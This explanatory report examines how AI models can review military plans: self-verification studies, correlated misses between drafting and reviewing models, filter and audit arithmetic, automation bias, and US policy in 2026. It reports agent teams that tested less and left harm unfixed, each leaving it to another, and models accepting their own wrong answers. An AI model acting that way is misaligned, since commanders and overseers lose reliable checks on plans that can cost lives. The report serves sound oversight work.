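By 2026, the best models could solve many of these puzzles without help. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of problems from four puzzle sets, and adding formal planning tools made almost no difference, but GPT-5.4 did much better with the tools than alone. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) still runs every plan through VAL, a program that checks plans against formal rules, because a model's plan is not guaranteed to be valid. Military plans have no complete list of rules for such a program to apply.

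### Whether reasoning models find their own errors

Better planning has not clearly made models better at reviewing themselves. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models as solvers and checkers of problems. They measured the benefit of a checker as:

gain = share of approved answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

In the example of 100 plans, 80 are sound. If the reviewer approves all 80 and misses 25% of the 20 faulty ones, it approves 85 plans, of which 94% are sound, a gain of 14 points over the share before review. If it misses 60%, it approves 92 plans, of which 87% are sound, a gain of 7 points.

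Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker in another family. Reasoning training made models more likely to accept their own wrong answers but better at checking answers from other families. One likely reason is that a reasoning model has already checked its answer while writing it, so a second check by the same model may mostly repeat the first. The two strongest families checked their work while writing in 73% and 96% of their answers, compared with 1% to 2% for the older families.

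Checking worked better for mathematics and logic than for factual questions, where a checker needs much the same knowledge as the solver. A reviewing model is therefore more likely to catch a timetable that contradicts itself than a factual error about an enemy missile.

A model can still find many of its own errors when asked to look for them. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 programs they had written that contained proven security flaws, and called 70 of them (79%) vulnerable. That figure is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%.

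*Verification Mirage* (2026) found that, on questions about medical images, every model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even after adjustment for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were. *Hard2Verify* (2025) shows why that adjustment matters. On advanced mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own answers, but GPT-5 was also worst at finding errors in Gemini's, so those errors may just have been hard to spot.

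More reasoning effort helps reviewing models catch errors, but they still miss many. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), three Claude 5.5 models reviewed changes to Django, a widely used web framework. They accepted fewer plausible but wrong changes at high effort than at low, though the share they accepted stayed between 45% and 78%.

### Agents that leave the checking to others

Several reviewers can also miss the same fault because each leaves it to another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both.

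The teams' programs usually caught fewer cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, about 35 with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less with the other two. On a second task, a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A good result from a single agent, or from a team on another task, therefore doesn't reliably predict how a team will do.

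Srinivasan and colleagues used a model to identify what the agents had done in the transcripts. Agents in teams tested the finished program on real data less often, and were less likely to try to fix harm when they found it. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility. Differences in testing, finding harm and trying to fix it accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, though the link was weaker for the news recommender.

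Review did not reliably help, whether it was done by separate reviewers, by coders checking each other's work or by the manager. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system did not make the results reliable either. The best remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone.

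Thunderforge's design, with specialist agents for different military domains, could have the same weakness. The logistics and artillery critics might both find that logistics and artillery need the same road, but each might leave the conflict for the other to raise. One reviewer should therefore have the whole plan and the authority to send back any annex. The evidence for this comes from software teams, whose scores partly reflect a choice between safety and cost, so the size of the effect on plan review is unknown.

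### What the models in a headquarters have in common

Two models in the same headquarters may share much more than their training. No one seems to have measured how much each shared factor contributes to missed faults, but it is easy to trace how each one leads to them.

**The same approved model.** If one model both drafts and reviews, anything it never learned is missing from both jobs.

Drafting and reviewing models can share errors when they rely on the same doctrine texts. In the staff college wargame, the model took the effects of air and artillery support from doctrine tables, and the staff thought these effects were far too high. A second model using the same tables would probably have confirmed the first model's ruling.

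**The same intelligence.** If no report mentions an enemy battalion, no model can point out that the plan ignores it.

The drafting and reviewing models can share an error when both rely on the same summary of the situation. Suppose an engineer reports that a bridge can carry 40 tonnes, but an officer types 60 into the summary. The drafting model writes a plan that sends 55-tonne tanks across, and the reviewing model misses the error because it checks the plan only against that summary.

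An error in the prompt can mislead a model even about something it would otherwise get right. *Pigeonholing* (2026) put wrong answers earlier in a conversation and found that they could lead models into mistakes on problems the models had been confident about. A reviewer that reads a mistaken summary first may be misled in a similar way, though the experiment used reasoning problems and science questions, not military plans.

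Adding reviewers does not catch errors that come from material all the models share. Suppose 8 of the 20 fatal faults come from the shared summary, and each reviewer independently misses 25% of the other 12. On average, one reviewer would let through 8 + 3 = 11 faulty plans, and two would let through 8 + 0.75 = 8.75. More reviewers could not bring the number below 8.

### What each remedy removes

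| Remedy | Shared cause it removes | What the reviewers still share |
|---|---|---|
| Another developer's model | Gaps peculiar to one model | Public training text and all the staff's material |
| A reviewer that works from the original sources | Errors in the summary | Errors in the sources |
| A calculator for times and distances | Errors in arithmetic | Wrong distances, speeds and start times |
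| A person who has not seen the draft | Errors common to language models, and the influence of the draft | Doctrine and intelligence |
| One reviewer responsible for the whole plan | Faults that each reviewer leaves to another | All the other causes |

**Another developer's model.** Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude. Because the errors were planted, the experiment does not show whether GPT-5.4 would find more of the errors Claude makes itself.

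A weaker reviewer can still be worth adding if its errors are different enough. When two reviewers have different miss rates, *m* and *k*, the chance that both miss a fault is:

*m* × *k* + *r* × √(*m*(1 − *m*) × *k*(1 − *k*))

Suppose the first reviewer misses 25% of faults. If a second reviewer also misses 25%, and its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's, the two together miss 15.6% of faults. If the second reviewer instead misses 45% but the correlation is 0.07, as in the comparison of strong and small judges, they miss 12.8%. The weaker model will probably also produce more false findings for the staff to check.

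Having the reviewer work from the original sources is the only remedy in the table that addresses the mistyped bridge limit. The reviewer should read the engineer's report, the order from above and the intelligence reports, and list the limits on the operation before it sees the plan. It can then compare its list with the plan and the summary. Song tested something different, withholding the original request from the reviewer, and found no clear effect. Nobody seems to have tested working from the sources on plans, but a staff could do so by planting errors in the summary and leaving the sources correct.

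A calculator does not share the models' errors in arithmetic, but if it is given a wrong route length, it will produce a precise but wrong arrival time. The nearest evidence for this remedy is the increase from 55 to 88 puzzles solved in the Blocksworld experiment, although VAL was programmed with every rule of the puzzle.

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared AI reviewers with 1,912 concerns that people had raised about instruction files for AI agents. The AI reviewers raised only 5% to 7% of the concerns that were checkable against facts. For concerns about whether an instruction should exist at all, the best of the three AI reviewers raised 2.2%. The AI reviewers may also have found valid problems that the people missed, which this comparison would not count. The result still suggests that people notice different things, especially in matters of judgement, so a person who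 has not seen the draft may catch errors that the drafting and reviewing models share.

An officer who reads a finished plan may adopt its assumptions, so it is safer for the officer to list the main risks and assumptions from the mission and the sources before reading the plan. This takes longer than reading the draft, and a staff may have time for it only on the most important plans.

None of these remedies corrects a false premise that everyone in the headquarters accepts. Correcting it requires new information, such as a reconnaissance report, or someone whose job is to question the premise, as Central Command's red team did when planners assumed that Afghan forces would hold.

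### Measuring shared misses with real faults

A staff can measure how much two reviewers overlap by giving both the same faulty plans. It should use faults that the drafting model made itself, like those that section chiefs found in the drafts at Fort Polk. Suppose there are 100 such faults, each reviewer misses 25 and both miss the same 16. Rearranging the first formula gives:

*r* = (0.16 − 0.25²) ÷ (0.25 × 0.75) = 0.52

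Independent reviewers would have missed only about 6 of the same faults. With 20 faults, the staff would be comparing about 3 shared misses with about 1, a difference too small to tell from chance.

Collecting 100 real faults will take many exercises, so section chiefs should record every error they correct in a model's draft. That record will leave out faults that the officers also missed, so after each exercise the staff should add any failure that the plan did not account for and that the sources would have revealed.

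## Deciding which human reviews a model may support or replace

Once a staff knows how many faults its reviewing model misses, it has to decide what the model should read, and when, relative to the human board (the officers who check a plan before the commander signs it). A model that is useful as an extra reader may be dangerous as a gatekeeper, even with the same miss rate.

### Four ways to combine a model and a board

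| Arrangement | Plans the board reads | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads first and the board receives its findings with each plan | All | The board looks only where the model pointed |
| The model filters and the board receives only the plans it flagged | Some | Faulty plans pass unread |
| The board decides first and the model then gives a second opinion | All | The board defends what it has already decided |
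| The model is the only reviewer | None | Nobody notices what the model misses |

The case for a first reader is that criticizing a plan early saves time. Planners told Gerber that constant challenge would slow them down, but Gerber replied that a bad assumption discovered in battle can take months or years to correct. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, at the US National Defense University, similarly argues that ethical, legal and policy limits work better when designers build them into AI systems and command workflows than when they depend on "episodic external review".

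The argument for a filter is that as faster drafting produces more plans, a board that insists on reading every one will read most of them badly. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *IFPV* that purely human planning and manually configured checks can no longer keep up with intense combat.

A board that uses a model only for a second opinion protects its own thinking. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, want people to work on a problem before they consult a model. This order saves the board no time, and the model's objections arrive when few people want to hear them. The model may also overlook what the people overlooked. In an exercise on 1 July 2025, Army strategists drafted a US response to a Chinese cyberattack and never mentioned Taiwan. The scenario did not mention it either, and the lead facilitator noticed that the model had failed to raise it. Wilcox and Metcalf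 conclude that such models cannot reason about situations without precedent. One exercise with a model that is now old is far too little evidence for that conclusion.

Few people openly defend using a model as the only reviewer. Wilcox and Metcalf, who oppose the idea, describe speculation that commanders will end up carrying out machine-made strategies that are valid but incomprehensible. A more modest case for it applies to a small unit with no red team and no time, where the alternative is no review. However, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute points out in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that a human planning staff has built-in checks and balances because it contains many kinds of expertise. A single model provides only one opinion. A staff should probably rely on a model as the only reviewer only for plans whose failure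 would do little harm and be easy to reverse.

All of this depends on how good the board is, and boards can be slow, biased and deferential. Gerber writes that planners under deadline tend to choose whatever seems most plausible, most digestible and least contentious, and recalls commanders struggling with uncomfortable analysis even when they recognised it was valid. Career concerns don't affect a model's reviews, but those reviews may still favour the views of whoever wrote the prompt. A fair test therefore compares the model with the actual board working at its usual speed. A staff can run this test by giving both the same plans with planted faults.

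### What a filter lets through

Suppose 20 of 100 plans contain a fatal fault. The model misses 25% of the faulty plans and wrongly flags 20% of the sound ones.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, so the board reads them | 15 | 16 | 31 |
| Passed unread | 5 | 64 | 69 |
| All plans | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The board's reading falls by more than two-thirds. About 7% of the passed plans are faulty, compared with 20% of the original hundred. But five plans with a fatal fault go to units without any officer on the board having read them.

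The board can find at most 15 of the 20 faulty plans among the 31 it reads, however carefully it reads them. If it would find 16 by reading all 100 plans, it is better off without the filter. But a board that rushes through 100 plans might find only 10. The filter gives it about three times as long for each plan, and if it then finds 13 of the 15, the filter has helped. The decision depends on how much better the board spots faulty plans when it has more time, which few staffs will have measured.

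The staff can also make the filter more cautious. If a stricter setting cut the miss rate to 10% but flagged 40% of the sound plans, the board would read 18 + 32 = 50 plans, and 2 faulty ones would pass. Whether catching three more faulty plans justifies reading 19 more plans depends on how much harm a faulty plan could do.

### Auditing the plans that pass

The filter's own output gives no sign of the five faulty plans. To find out about them, the board has to read a random sample of the plans that passed. The calculation is:

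estimated misses = faulty plans in the sample × (plans passed ÷ plans sampled)

miss rate = estimated misses ÷ (estimated misses + faulty plans found among those flagged)

Suppose that over several months the filter handles 300 plans and passes 207. The board reads 69 of these, one in three, and finds 5 faulty. It also finds 45 faulty plans among those the filter flagged. The filter therefore missed an estimated 5 × 3 = 15 faulty plans, which gives a miss rate of 15 ÷ (15 + 45) = 25%.

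A small sample with no faults proves very little. In the original hundred plans, a board that reads 10 of the 69 passed plans has a 45% chance of finding none of the five faulty ones. If it reads 20, the chance is still 17%. It must read 31 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, which doubles its work if it already reads the 31 plans that did not pass.

Measuring the miss rate takes much longer than detecting that it isn't zero:

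| Passed plans the board reads | Faulty plans found | Plausible long-run miss rate | Plans handled, if the board reads one passed plan in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 5 | 13% to 42% | 300 |
| 138 | 10 | 15% to 37% | 600 |
| 276 | 20 | 18% to 33% | 1,200 |
| 552 | 40 | 20% to 31% | 2,400 |

These ranges treat the number of faulty plans among those flagged as exact, so the true ranges are slightly wider.

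Hardly any headquarters writes 1,200 plans before its model changes. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires new frontier models to be adopted within 30 days of their release. The count starts again with each new model. Several headquarters could pool their samples if they use the same model, prompt and settings. A staff that produces a handful of plans a month should have its board read them all, because a filter would save little time and the staff couldn't measure how well it works.

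The audit also depends on how carefully the board reads. If it finds 80% of the faulty plans in both the sample and the flagged group, the estimate stays at 25%, because both counts fall in proportion. But the board may read less carefully when it knows that the model has passed a plan. If it finds only 40% of the faulty plans in the sample, and still 80% of those flagged, then in the example of 300 plans it would find 2 in the sample and 36 among those flagged. The estimated miss rate would be 6 ÷ (6 + 36) = 14%, instead of the true 25%. The staff should therefore mix the sampled plans with the flagged ones, and hold back the model's findings until the board has written down its own.

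### How people respond to a machine's verdict

Automation bias, the psychologists' term for excessive reliance on a machine, can lead people to act on wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alert. Using a model as a filter or first reader creates many opportunities for the second kind of error.

The most relevant military experiment measured only the first. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) showed aircraft to 236 West Point cadets. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, which the researchers attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

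In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for 702 young, university-educated members of the public. The advice was correct in many of those trials. For trials with wrong advice, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets' training may explain the gap, but the public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

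Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials, about as often as the public did (45.1%). This figure probably overstates the cadets' distrust. It is based on 516 trials, but AI advice appeared in four of the nine conditions, so the easier rounds should have produced only about 236 × 5 × 4 ÷ 9 = 524 trials with AI advice of any kind. The 516 must therefore include many trials in which the cadet agreed with the advice from the start and had nothing to change.

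Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Officers may therefore respond sensibly to a model's verdicts if each one is reported with the model's measured miss rate. However, the cadets were identifying aircraft in seconds, which is very different from reading a plan.

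Wilcox and Metcalf describe a case much closer to planning. In a game at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025, a team had Donovan, a Scale AI system running GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers discouraged its use at first, and once they allowed it, the team immediately asked it for solutions. Its plan ignored limits on resources. The players realised this half an hour into the game, but one of them still deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The delay nearly made them lose the game. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and one player's remark cannot show how common such deference is.

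Neither the West Point experiment nor the war college's game tested whether officers read a plan less carefully after a model has passed it. Suppose a board reviews all 100 plans and sees the model's verdict on each. If the board normally finds 80% of faulty plans but only 40% of those the model has passed, it would miss three of the five faulty plans that the model missed, instead of one.

A more accurate model could make over-reliance worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more errors of reliance with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, in which the most effective remedies encouraged people to verify the machine's output independently. A board would do this by reading the plan before seeing the model's verdict.

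False alarms may instead lead people to disregard the model's flags. In the worked example, 16 of the 31 flagged plans are sound, and that proportion rises when fewer plans are faulty. If only 4 plans in 100 were faulty, roughly six flags in seven would be false. An officer who has found twenty flagged plans in a row to be sound is likely to skim the next. Kane and Chaudhry warn that people in the field bypass systems they don't trust. It is unknown how many false flags a planning board will tolerate, but a staff can plant a few faulty plans among the flagged ones and see whether the board still finds them after several months.

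### Checking in layers

A staff can use different review arrangements for different kinds of fault. A reviewer needs no judgement to detect many of the faults in the Fort Polk drafts, but needs a great deal to assess an assumption about an ally.

| Layer | What it checks | What happens when it finds a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | Unit names, march times, fuel, bridge limits | The plan returns to its author at once |
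| Reviewing model | Contradictions between annexes, missing tasks, unstated assumptions | A named officer answers the finding |
| Human board and commander | Whether the premises are true, the plan serves the commander's intent and the risk is worth taking | The commander changes, rejects or accepts |

The software can be the only reviewer of arithmetic, provided that someone has checked its inputs. The model can do the first check for contradictions and omissions. On questions about the enemy, allies and risk, the model should review the plan after the board does, so that the board doesn't start from the model's assumptions.

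*IFPV*, from Zhengzhou University in China, combines some of these layers and adds simulated combat. Agents based on language models plan an air attack on a defended command centre. One proposes routes, another estimates the success, losses and time for each route, and a third gives every aircraft its actions. The Validator, a program which is not a language model, then checks the plan against fixed rules and returns any violation for repair. Finally, a simulator runs the plan against air defences controlled by a small language model trained to predict where the attackers will go. The attackers cannot change the plan during the run.

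Against the simplest opponent, which made no such predictions, plans from the full set of agents succeeded 86% of the time and lost 1.33 aircraft on average, compared with 72% and 2.28 for plans that a single model wrote in one step. Against the trained opponent, the full system's plans succeeded 61% of the time. Huang and colleagues also removed each planning agent in turn to measure its contribution. A builder would most like to know how much the rule-checking helped, but the results don't show this because they never removed only the Validator.

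The evidence that the trained opponent is a stricter test is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary reports a 31.8% rise in the average share of attacks that failed, but the detailed results show a rise of only about 5 percentage points, from 66.2% against the simplest opponent to 71.5% against the trained one.

A general-purpose language model, GLM-5, was a much weaker opponent. Plans from three other models succeeded 71% of the time against it, compared with 40% against the simplest opponent and 34% against the trained one. Some of GLM-5's results seem to rest on very few runs. Still, a staff that has a language model play the enemy should first check that the model can beat a plan known to be bad.

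Huang and colleagues then compared three rankings of seven plans, made by a language model that read them, by human experts and by the simulation. The experts ordered one of the 21 pairs of plans differently from the simulation (tau 0.90), and the model ordered four differently (tau 0.62). One plan flew into the defenders' fire and came sixth in the simulation, but the model ranked it fourth. These results give some support for keeping experts above the model, but seven plans are very few. The simulation's ranking may also be unreliable. Another set of results gives success rates for seven plans numbered the same way, and Plan 7, which the simulation ranked last, has the highest rate. If these are the same plans, the ranking is hard to trust.

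The simulator covers aircraft and air defences in two dimensions. It scores a plan on success, losses, ammunition and how closely the aircraft kept to their routes. A commander would also need to know whether destroying the command centre is worth the risk of a wider war, which the simulator does not score.

### Who signs, and who has to answer

Under the law of war, commanders are responsible for minimising civilian casualties as far as feasible, whatever technology they use, as the Oregon broadcaster KTVZ explains. They can take advice from military lawyers, but they cannot pass the responsibility to a reviewing model. The commander should therefore sign the plan whether the model supports or replaces human review.

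A person's signature adds little if they have no time to read the plan. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control as AI shortens the time for intervening. A filter can turn approval into a formality without anyone intending it. A commander who adopts the filter in the example accepts that about 5 of every 69 plans it passes will have a fatal fault. The commander should sign for that risk separately, in a document that states the measured miss rate.

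Planners also need to respond to findings, as Central Command's experience showed. Gerber argues that a red team's warnings become "noise" when they reach commanders only as optional briefings and planners don't have to explain why they rejected them.

Gerber's proposed remedy comes from the US intelligence agencies. Since 2015, by Gerber's account, Intelligence Community Directive 203 has required their analysts to identify core assumptions, present credible alternatives and document why they set those alternatives aside. Gerber wants to hold military plans to the same standard by requiring commanders to hear the red team's findings and planners to write down why they set any aside. Every update of a plan would also include an audit of its core assumptions. Forecasts could trigger an extra audit, for example when they suggest that an allied government is becoming less stable.

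The same duty can apply to a model's findings. Take the earlier example of a bridging company that cannot reach the river before 0630. The staff could answer it in any of these ways:

| Answer | Example | Who may give it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | The company now departs at 0300 | The officer responsible for the annex |
| Rejected, with a reason | The route is 30 km long, not 50 | The officer responsible for the annex |
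| Risk accepted | The lead battalion may wait half an hour on the bank | The commander |

Writing one line adds little to the time an officer already spends checking the finding. It also gives the staff a running count of false findings without further work. Officers may start to reject everything with a stock phrase, so someone outside the planning team should check a few rejections each month.

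The record should let an investigator reconstruct the review after a failure. It should include the version of the plan the model read, the source documents, the exact model and prompt, every finding, the response to it, and the name of the person who responded. If the model filters plans for the board, the staff must also record which plans no board member read. Otherwise, an investigator can't tell whether the board missed a fault or never saw the plan.

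### Official rules in 2026

US policy in 2026 covers weapons much more fully than plans. The main rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last updated in 2023, requires that the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive doesn't cover software that gives commanders ranked courses of action. They consider this a serious gap, because such software can introduce errors and bias into lethal decisions while a human appears to remain in charge.

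The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, orders faster adoption of AI across national security. It states that commanders remain accountable, but in a passage about civil liberties and privacy, and it does not require a human to review plans. It also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. That deadline was close when the Washington Examiner published *Trump's AI mandate* in early September, so a staff should check for a newer text before relying on the 2023 version of the directive.

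Kane and Chaudhry criticize the memorandum for not saying which office must ensure that AI systems are reliable. This is mostly fair, although the memorandum does give the Pentagon (acting through the director of the National Security Agency) and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard testing methods. By February 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only 3 of its 10 posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*), so a headquarters should not expect much outside help with its own tests.

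Congress was considering stricter rules in June. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that a House defence bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to AI "used for operational planning", which Clark called a big change. The Senate's version would bar the use of AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill doesn't explain what that judgement would look like. A commander might therefore claim to comply whether they had read the whole plan or only glanced at a model's verdict.

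Coalition staffs have a further difficulty because allies word their policies differently. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, identifies three policy wordings among Australia's coalition partners and offers draft procedures for units to use until formal doctrine catches up. Other headquarters can draft their own interim procedures. A local order could specify the arrangement for each kind of plan, the officer who responds to each kind of finding, and the miss rate above which the board must go back to reading everything.
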